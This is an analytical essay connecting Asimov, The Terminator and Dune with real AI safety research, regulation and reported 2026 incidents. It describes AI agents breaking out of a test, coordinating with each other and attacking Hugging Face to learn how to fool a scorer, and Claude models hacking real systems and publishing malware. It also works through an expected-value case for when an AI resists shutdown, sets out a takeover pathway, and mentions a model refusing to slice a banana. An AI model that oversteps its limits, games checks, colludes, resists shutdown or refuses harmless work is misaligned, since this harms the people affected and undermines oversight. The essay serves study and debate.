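In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy under the First Law. They seem to be making small errors, such as producing too much steel and delaying a canal. The world's political leader, Stephen Byerley, suspects that members of a movement against the Machines are ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him that the Machines expected this and allowed for it. The errors are deliberate and remove the movement's members from influential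 jobs while doing them as little harm as possible. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Since humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves first, and they tell nobody. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because there will be no more wars.

The takeover follows from the second half of the First Law. A machine that only had to avoid injuring people would have no reason to manage their economy, but one that must also prevent harm always has a reason to seek more control. That reasoning would hold outside the book, but the happy result would not, because it depends on Asimov's stipulation that the Machines know what is good for humanity.

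He later named the extended rule the Zeroth Law, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985): a robot may not harm humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing. A robot in the novel allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because it judges that humanity will benefit from having to settle other planets. It cannot be sure that it is right, and the uncertainty destroys its brain.

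### The laws as a model and as a warning

On 15 July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened in American cinemas, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". The institute hoped to use the film's publicity to persuade people that Asimov's laws were not a serious plan for AI. The film's plot is roughly that of Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", with violence added. A central computer decides that it can protect humanity only by ruling it, and sends robots to confine people to their homes.

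In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) called the constraints in the film extremely dangerous and inadequate as an approach to moral AI. The institute wanted instead to create "a mind that is humane in nature". The film works as a counterexample, because anyone who thinks the laws would guarantee safety has to explain what rules out the computer's reasoning. But the film doesn't support the institute's alternative. A designer who tries to give a machine humane values also has to find out whether it has acquired them.

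The European Parliament used Asimov's Laws in nearly the opposite way in its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem and Čapek's robots, and lists the laws, including the Zeroth, under its general principles. According to the text, they "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

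It is strange to treat Asimov's laws as duties on manufacturers. The First Law would become something like a product safety requirement. The Second would oblige a company to make robots that obey anyone who gives them an order. It is hard to see what the Third could require, except perhaps that robots be durable.

The resolution also had little legal force. The passage on Asimov is a recital, part of the preamble that explains why the Parliament is acting. In the operative part, the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on liability for robots. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) explains. The Commission responded that May with a paper on product liability, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, according to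 the National Law Review. The code of conduct for engineers attached to the resolution was voluntary.

In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nevejans (2016) argued that the draft resolution was wrong, for scientific and cultural reasons, to mention Asimov's laws and robot consciousness. She thought that old tales such as the golem had left Western readers afraid of artificial creatures, while Japanese readers had grown up with the friendly robot Astro Boy. She also urged legislators to resist calls, based on science fiction, to make robots legal persons. The adopted recital still mentions Asimov but not consciousness. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

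### Rules for the people who make robots

A group of British researchers had already rejected the laws as a basis for regulation. In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another public funding body gathered about 25 roboticists, lawyers, artists and social scientists in the New Forest. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who took part, wrote in a blog post from the meeting, *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (Winfield, 2010), that he had always insisted the laws had no value because Asimov had devised them to create plots.

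The group published five principles the following year, which a journal later reprinted as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). They objected to Asimov's laws because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or understand every order when people themselves often can't. They also pointed out that Asimov's own characters keep finding loopholes. Their main objection was that the laws are addressed to robots, as if robots were people, when only the people who design and use robots can be subject to a law. Joanna Bryson, one of the group, explained that they wrote the first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. She adds in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) that they feared companies and governments would hold robots responsible to avoid blame themselves.

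| Asimov's law | The principle that corrects it |
|---|---|
| A robot may not injure people | People should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm, except for national security |
| A robot must obey people | Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law |
| A robot must protect itself | Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure |

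The fourth principle forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users, for example by faking emotions, and the fifth requires that people can find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into their robots. The exception for national security answers a complaint about Asimov's laws in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009). Singer wrote that the armed forces paid for much of the research on robots and wanted machines that could kill, would not take orders from just anyone and had no concern for their own survival.

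These principles settle who is responsible for an accident. They are less help to an engineer who accepts that responsibility and wants to prevent one, because somebody still has to decide what the machine should do when nobody is watching it. Singer quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who explained that Asimov's laws were useless for this purpose because they "are in English" and nobody knew how to program that. The Parliament gave the same reason eight years later. Language models have since removed this obstacle, because an engineer can now write a rule in English, put it in a model's instructions and see whether the model applies it.

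### Testing a language model on fictional decisions

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, used this ability in *SciFi-Benchmark* to compare a real model with the machines of fiction. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google language model, to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It produced 824 titles, including 95 scientific books. For each title, the model recalled the important decisions, described the situation, stated what the machine did and generated better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

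Three people rated only a small part of this material, marking 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The questions came from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed. The raters approved of 21.2% of the decisions the machines made in the original works. When the researchers asked Gemini whether each answer was desirable, its labels matched the raters' 79.4% of the time.

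The two percentages measure different things. Gemini's 79.4% corresponds to 150 correct verdicts out of 189. The 21.2% covers only the decisions made by machines in the stories, and if each question contributes at most one such decision, it can only be seven out of 33. A few different plots would have changed that percentage a lot.

The low figure is still informative about the six works. The raters cast 438 votes for desirable and 348 for undesirable, so a machine that chose among the answers at random would probably have done better than HAL and Skynet. The researchers warn that the need to entertain may draw attention away from duller safety problems, a concern similar to Bostrom's good-story bias.

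The model also labeled the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. It attributed 14.8% of cases to misinterpreted instructions, 14.6% to utilitarian calculation (as in "The Evitable Conflict"), 11.9% to conflicting goals (as in "Runaround"), and 5.1% to self-preservation. These labels cover far more of the genre than the six works do, but they depend on the model's memory, which is unreliable. In one of the "Runaround" questions, it swapped the Second and Third Laws. It also listed Skynet's motive as preserving the planet, but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself.

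Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Gemini rejected that plan, even when they tried to trick it into accepting. They argue more broadly that general intelligence may naturally bring common sense with it, so a system powerful enough to carry out the plan would be unlikely to misunderstand its instructions so badly.

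This may well be right about misunderstanding, but it does not answer Bensinger's point that a system can know what people want without caring. Gemini was grading answers written by others, many of them from stories it already knew, and it had nothing to gain from the bad ones. As with Mythos 5, a model that judges an action correctly may still behave badly. So the gap between 21.2% and 79.4% cannot be used to estimate how often a real system would do what HAL did.

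### Rules written from stories

For each work, the researchers then had the model write rules that would have prevented the bad decisions, which produced more than 13,000 rules. A second procedure went through these one at a time, discarding 1,446 that overlapped with a more important rule and 579 that had ethical problems, until it had a short list of 128.

A third procedure had the model find problems in a rule and rewrite it, up to ten times. One rule derived from *R.U.R.* prohibited a robot from starting violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The model flagged that a robot could use the exception to justify hurting people, and rewrote the rule to forbid self-defence that put a human at any risk. The British group had removed its own self-defence clause in 2010.

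The researchers call such a list a *constitution*. They put it in the model's instructions and ask whether a proposed action violates it. They also test each list in an "adversary" mode, telling the model that its sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still follow the constitution. This crudely imitates a corrupted system, but it shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the rules and how much from the model.

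A companion study, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), tested the rules on more ordinary dangers. Its ASIMOV benchmark uses injury reports from American hospitals and photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator has added hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table. It also includes the science fiction questions, which supply 153 of its 1,140 human labels. The scores are the percentage of Gemini's verdicts that matched people's.

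| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from fiction, rewritten up to ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| 128 rules from images, rewritten up to ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Rules from fiction did almost as well as rules from pictures of real rooms, so the stories evidently contain usable warnings. But in normal mode no constitution in the table improved on the bare model by much more than four percentage points. Even that comparison is biased towards the constitutions, because without one the researchers had to ask whether an action was desirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule. Most of the benefit appears when something has reversed the model's judgement. The two best constitutions are also far longer than the Three Laws, at about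 300,000 characters each compared with 370.

On the science fiction questions, a version of Asimov's laws that the model had rewritten once got the highest score in normal mode, 95.8%, compared with 91.0% for the original laws. In adversary mode, the same rewriting cut the laws' score from 70.9% to 45.0%. The companion study gives a likely reason. A robot that may never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model amended the First Law to let the robot minimise harm instead. The amendment is sensible for a robot with good judgement, but it gives one with bad judgement much more freedom. The plot of "The Evitable Conflict" depends on the same replacement of a fixed prohibition with a judgement about the greater good.

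### Principles that a model learns and weighs

AI companies also write constitutions, but they use them in training. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the company trains it on the results. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. In most of the rest, the company explains its reasons and asks the model to weigh competing considerations. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Asimov's Second Law has no such ranking, which is why Singer asked whether Osama bin Laden should be able to order someone else's robot about.

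Asimov's objections apply to these documents to different degrees, and deadlock is the least worrying. Weighing principles can still lead to deadlock, as it did for Speedy, but Speedy's weights were fixed in advance and did not reflect why the men wanted selenium. A language model can consider the purpose of an order, and if it still cannot decide, it can ask. All three raters in *SciFi-Benchmark* approved of a robot in Speedy's position that sent a distress signal.

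Vague words are still a problem, though a smaller one. Singer mentions an Asimov story in which robots obey the laws and still commit genocide, because their definition of "human" covers only one group. A model that has learned the word "human" from millions of texts is unlikely to make that mistake by accident, but it can still apply a rule foolishly. In a live demonstration of the ASIMOV system, the model objected to slicing a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution works without common sense to interpret it.

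"The Evitable Conflict" raises the hardest objection, and it applies more strongly to principles that a model weighs than to rigid rules. The better a system is at reasoning about what benefits people, the more easily it can find a case for overruling them. Anthropic addresses this by asking Claude, at least for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement. The Machines would have violated that priority by concealing their plan from Byerley. This is a better safeguard than anything in the Three Laws, which never require a robot to be open about what it is doing. Its drawback is that a system that really did know better would have to let people make mistakes.

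All of this assumes that the model follows its principles, which developers, unlike Asimov, cannot take for granted. His robots misbehave because of the laws' content or conflicts between them, and almost never because they fail to follow the laws. Mythos 5 occasionally attacked despite an explicit order not to, even though no higher law justified disobeying. Developers can look for such failures only by testing, which is less reliable when a model can recognise a test.

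## The Terminator and the picture of a hostile machine

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is the most famous story of the kind that Asimov had grown tired of. The film and its sequels are about Skynet, a military computer network that starts a nuclear war against the people who built it. People now use the name Skynet both to warn about AI and to dismiss such warnings.

### What Skynet does and why

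In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted its new defence computers to run everything. The network "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not only those on the enemy side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. When it is losing the war against the survivors, it sends a human-looking machine back in time to kill their leader's mother.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the US military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence on 4 August 1997, with no human involvement in its decisions. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike that will destroy its enemies in America. The resulting war kills three billion people.

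*Terminator 2* changes the lesson of the first film. In the soldier's version, Skynet decides on its own initiative to destroy humanity, so the mistake seems to be building such a mind at all. In the sequel, people connect Skynet to nuclear weapons and stop checking its decisions, and it attacks when they try to switch it off. Wiener feared that operators would try to stop a machine too late, as they do here.

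### A warning and a dismissal

In July 2026, news spread that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July. The name conveyed that a machine had escaped its makers' control. Kellman and Bahr add that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

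Officials use the film to make a different point. In March 2026, a spokesman for China's defence ministry objected to the American military's use of AI to influence decisions in war, warning that the dystopia of *The Terminator* "could one day come true" (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, 2026). Ten years earlier, the American general Paul Selva spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", in which machines can decide whom to kill, and do it, before people have agreed on the rules. Both men were worried about governments letting machines control weapons. A treaty against autonomous weapons might satisfy them, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no weapons and which nobody had ordered.

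Others bring up science fiction to end the discussion. The day after "Skynet Day", Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios (2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence its AI policy. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and warned that overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. That warning may be correct, but it concerns the economic effects of precautions, so it would be just as true if the danger were real, and calling the danger science fiction does not support it. Huang was more careful on an earlier podcast, where he said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful or the fearful view entirely, according to TechSpot.

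The linguist Emily Bender has a better version of the dismissal, because she points to a specific difference between the films and reality. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) summarises her view that current AI tools share little with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction, and that their immediate harms deserve more attention. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a chatbot to feel resentment. It answers the wider worry only if a system must think and feel like a person before it can do serious damage, and the OpenAI agents broke into a company whether or not they felt anything.

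### Hatred or indifference

Many of the people who worry most about AI also reject the comparison. In March 2021, the host of the policy podcast *The Weeds* played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*. She thought stories in which robots come to hate humanity and arrive with guns had damaged the field, because listeners reasonably found them ridiculous. She preferred to compare AI with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

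Yudkowsky had taken a similar position in a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. Harris brought up the film to set aside what he called a "cartoon fear" of machines that spontaneously become malicious. Yudkowsky agreed, joking that journalists annoyed people on all sides by putting a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said that nobody sensible expected computer chips to defy the laws of physics and acquire a wish to hurt people, so any harm would need an ordinary cause.

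Eden (2016) wrote in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence. An indifferent system harms people because they are in its way or because it can use what they need. Eden complained that critics kept attacking film plots and attributing them to researchers who had taken pains to reject them.

Another complaint is that a metal skeleton with a rifle suggests the danger lies in armed machines, which people could decline to build or defeat in battle. A network that already controls missiles, money or software needs no body, and if it were far cleverer than its opponents, there would be no long war for heroes to win.

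skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the advocates had misremembered the film. Skynet never expresses hatred. In one film it attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the next because they are trying to turn it off. Staying switched on is the textbook instrumental goal, so Skynet behaves much as Yudkowsky's own theory says a machine might. The speech comparing humanity to a plague comes from *The Matrix*. Even Eden, who calls Skynet malevolent, notes that some theorists expect self-preservation to emerge in an AI without anyone programming it.

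Skluug is right about the dialogue, and the sequel adds further evidence. The resistance captures a Terminator, reprograms it and sends it back to protect a child, which it does as single-mindedly as its predecessor tried to kill his mother. The machine has no hatred of people, only a different goal from its predecessor's.

"Indifference" does not describe Skynet well either. The word may suggest accidental damage, like a road built through an ants' nest, whereas Skynet deliberately targets and kills people. A machine that hated people would keep killing them even after nobody could threaten it, but Skynet kills to protect itself and would then have no further reason to. The films never show this situation because the survivors keep fighting.

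### Whether the shared premises are enough

According to skluug, the film and the serious worry both rest on the premises that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The film's time travel is absurd, but people aren't asking about that when they ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator*.

The premise about power concerns the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That report came out before the summer's break-ins, but they do not refute it. The film also shows that a system can become powerful without being much cleverer than people. The military gives Skynet control of the missiles, so it does not have to outwit anyone to get them, and its machines then fight a fairly even war. For skluug, the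 lack of a convincing superintelligence only means that the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". But people can also refuse to hand over such power. A government that kept its missiles off the network would remove the film's first step, however clever the network became.

The claim that an AI may not share our goals is almost certainly true, but it is too weak to support the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe. We already live alongside companies and foreign governments that do not share all our goals. A catastrophe requires a system whose goals make people an obstacle and which accepts few limits on how it removes them. The film meets this condition by having the operators try to shut the machine down.

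Whether a system would then resist depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Suppose it puts the chance of achieving its goal at 0.9 if it stays on, 0.2 if it accepts shutdown, and 0.1 if it resists and loses. If resistance works with probability *s*, resisting is the better choice when

0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) > 0.2

which is true whenever *s* is above 0.125. A one-in-seven chance of winning is enough. But suppose that another system would take over the job and succeed with probability 0.85. The 0.2 becomes 0.85, and *s* must now exceed about 0.94. Skynet has no replacement and controls a nuclear arsenal, so on this reckoning it fights. A system with a thousand duplicates working on the same problem might reasonably let itself be switched off. Self-preservation is useful for most goals, as skluug assumes, but only while the goal depends on that particular system surviving.

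Some advocates dislike the comparison because they expect a different kind of disaster. Dylan Matthews argued in the news site Vox that an AI catastrophe would be creepier than the film, citing a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he considered control of the military a central example, and that this half of his scenario "really is more like Terminator".

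skluug suspects that most denials have little to do with any such detail. People think the film is silly, advocates do not want to look silly, and so they say the two are unalike. The post calls this fundamentally dishonest. Its author later withdrew some of the charge, accepting that "like" is a matter of judgement and that a busy official may hear only one sentence, in which case the image that sticks is a robot treading on skulls. That is a fair concession, but Piper's alternative has a gap of its own. A tobacco company knowingly sells a harmful product, and cigarettes have no aims that could conflict with the company's. Philip Morris is a good comparison for reckless AI companies and a poor one for an AI that resists its makers.

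### What the OpenAI agents wanted

Until 2026, all sides of this dispute had to guess at the motives of a machine that attacked someone without orders, but that year's break-ins left records. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a much stranger account of the attack than the headlines did.

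OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a specific weakness in a program, which was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct text for any task. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the text improperly, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face held clues, and were mostly looking for those rather than for the answers. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had.

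Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
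| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list includes neither hostility to people nor a wish to survive. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators thought Sol might have described the agents too charitably. They could not question the other model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. But the messages the agents sent one another and the projects they had been working on for days also support the finding about the scorer.

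The agents generally knew that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Knowing it was wrong occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher under false pretences. None of them alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

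### What the Claude models believed

The head of an Anthropic security team called the OpenAI case "the first true AI safety incident". About a week later, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times, and in August it found a fourth case, from January. These were separate from the incident that UK AISI reported. In all four, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and the model did have access.

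Anthropic first treated the cases mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it revised this assessment and identified two faults: "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic concedes that it should not have inferred what Claude believed solely from what Claude said.

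The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target in its instructions. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

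Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate the same incidents.

### Where the film fits and where it does not

The investigators found no sign of hatred, so the advocates who rejected the comparison were right about that. But "indifference" describes the models less well than those advocates might have expected. Mythos 5 made excuses here, as it did in the UK AISI test, and an agent with no concern for people would have had no reason to veto a deceptive email. These models gave some weight to other people's interests, but usually too little to outweigh the task.

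Skynet's resistance to shutdown, which is central to skluug's case, has no clear counterpart among the OpenAI agents. Several did nearly the reverse, running experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own scores because the results would help the others. One asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Others hesitated, and their peers pressed them to keep their promises. A system that expects its duplicates to carry on would be expected to act this way, but a researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be the simpler explanation. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some reported the loss to the group and others decided to wait. This was a weak test of how they would treat an operator trying to shut them down, because most of the agents had already stopped, apparently when an outside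 process ended their runs without warning.

The human side of *Terminator 2* fits better. On 4 July, the agents used an internal system at OpenAI so heavily that it failed. The company investigated, paused some tests, fixed a weakness and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents had found another way to communicate, and they kept working for days without anyone stopping them. As in the film, people had left a fast system to run by itself and noticed late. But they had not given it any weapons, and Hugging Face could still shut it out by cancelling its credentials.

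Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the resemblance could soon become closer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. If governments and armed forces also depended on those models by then, the agents could seize physical power.

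Her percentage is an impression of how far the agents' behaviour has moved, not a probability, and the route has many steps. If there were five, and each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the probability of all five would be about 17%. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it is still far too high to ignore. Some steps would also be easier to prevent than others. OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so nobody yet knows how well such agents could conceal themselves if they tried. Military dependence would develop in the open, through decisions that governments could refuse to make.

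## Dune and the call to ban thinking machines

Some people want governments to forbid the most capable machines, as well as keep AI away from weapons. Many of them call this a Butlerian Jihad, after a revolt in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). About ten thousand years before the novel opens, people destroyed their computers and robots, and their religion has forbidden thinking machines ever since. Herbert never narrates the revolt, and his characters mention it so briefly that readers have drawn at least three different policies from it.

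### Butler, Erewhon and Turing

On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth, and he thought it would be the machine. Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to tools. He argued that people keep the machines that serve them best and model the next ones on those, so machines improve as animals do, only much faster. He added that people also keep making machines better able to regulate themselves.

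Butler expected humanity's machine successors to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need humans to feed, repair and build them. He thought people would probably be better off than before, but would gradually and willingly lose their supremacy as more of them spent their lives tending machines. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* instead describes these successors as hostile.

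Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. He says that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. But that would show only that people depend on machines, as they depend on farming. Dependence becomes servitude only when the thing people depend on can make demands of them. Steam engines couldn't do that, but a sufficiently capable AI might. The letter is also partly a joke. In a footnote, Butler identifies a useless bump on his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ.

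Butler developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator reaches a remote country and learns that a revolution there destroyed many of its machines. A professor had persuaded people that machines would eventually supplant humanity. He admitted that the existing ones were harmless, but he feared how fast they were improving and wanted to stop them while people still could. His followers destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agreed on after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen.

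Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, used the novel *Erewhon* as a forecast. In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass people, since they would not die and could improve by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, we should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He left out the novel's revolution, in which people act on the professor's warning before any machine takes control. He expected opposition, especially from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought their fear was probably mistaken. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

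### What Herbert wrote

According to an essay in Sci Phi Journal, the name of Herbert's Butlerian Jihad alludes to Samuel Butler. The essay notes that the first *Dune* novel gives the revolt only a few lines and a glossary entry. The glossary describes it as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted 93 years. Its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

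*Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) reproduces the conversation early in the novel that contains the most quoted lines. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful religious sisterhood, has just tested the young hero, Paul Atreides, with a box that causes terrible pain. She tells him that men once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping this would set them free, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers with the commandment. She replies that it should have forbidden any machine that would "counterfeit a human mind".

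In her account, the machines do nothing on their own initiative. People gave up their judgement voluntarily, and whoever owned the machines took advantage. Her amendment also changes the rule from forbidding any machine that resembles a mind (a *likeness*) to forbidding one that passes for a mind without being one (a *counterfeit*). A strict reader might therefore allow a machine that really thought and ban a chatbot that only seemed to.

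Herbert complicated the story in his sequels. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II, who remembers his ancestors' lives, says that the revolt targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had let machines take over their sense of beauty and the sense of self from which they make judgements. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), the leader of the Bene Gesserit recognises "mob motivation" as the force that had powered the revolt.

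McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, treats that last remark as Herbert's warning against moral panic and concludes that the revolt was a war on technocracy, never on the tools. That conclusion goes too far, because Leto says "as much as", which makes the machines a target too, and the glossary lists the kinds of machines the revolt opposed. The word "mob" also describes how a revolt spreads without settling whether its grievance was just. But McBryde is right to ask who is speaking, because the Reverend Mother belongs to an order near the top of the society that emerged from the revolt, and so has good reason to approve of it.

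Herbert's own opinion was different. In *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a book about home computers, he dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would one day defeat human intelligence as a scare story: "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." He blamed how people use their tools and what they believe about them. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* suggests that the revolt was mainly a convenient way to set a novel in the far future without computers, so that he could write about power and society instead. The commandment in *Dune* is therefore poor evidence even of what Herbert himself thought.

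### The prequels' war against robots

Herbert died in 1986. *Dune notes*, a collection of passages and comments on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, quotes the scholar Willis McNelly, who said that he and Herbert had been planning a novel about the Jihad together. Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson later wrote *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) and two sequels. In their version, a computer network called Omnius rules many planets and keeps people as slaves, and the revolt starts when one of its robots kills Serena Butler's small son. They kept a little of the Reverend Mother's account, in that ambitious humans had first used machines to seize power. Omnius took over when one of those humans delegated too much to his software.

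*Dune notes* argues that this war contradicts the original novels. Herbert's characters say that computer brains "guided" people, which would be an odd way to describe slavery and extermination. In one inherited memory of the revolt, a preacher complains that machines cannot set guidelines for humans, but doesn't mention killing. Paul's sister Alia also remembers the revolt, yet she longs for a "compliant machine" to advise her and thinks nobody could distrust one. That would make little sense if she remembered a machine that tried to wipe out humanity.

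The argument from vocabulary is convincing. The evidence from Alia is weaker, because in that novel a dead ancestor's personality is taking over her mind. Herbert did imagine machines that exterminate people, but he placed them in the future. In *God Emperor of Dune*, a young woman has a vision of seeking machines closing in on the last humans, who cower in burrows. Leto's remedy is to scatter humanity so widely that no enemy could find everyone.

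Essayists now mostly cite Frank Herbert's version. McBryde says the revolt was against people who used machines to dominate others. Settecase calls it a revolt against the machines themselves, but thinks its implicit warning is about people who use machines to control other people. Popular Science also describes a campaign to destroy the machines, and says the cause was the ruling class of technocrats that had grown up around them. It adds that the Reverend Mother's line is circulating again on social media. Someone who knows only the name "Butlerian Jihad" will probably imagine a war between people and robots, which is closer to the prequels than to Herbert's version.

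### From fan reference to political slogan

In 2014, Elon Musk recommended the Dune series on Twitter, writing that Herbert "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence". This attributes the novels' commandment against thinking machines to Herbert himself, who had dismissed the danger of such machines in print. Musk may still be right about limits, but he would need to argue for them without relying on Herbert's authority.

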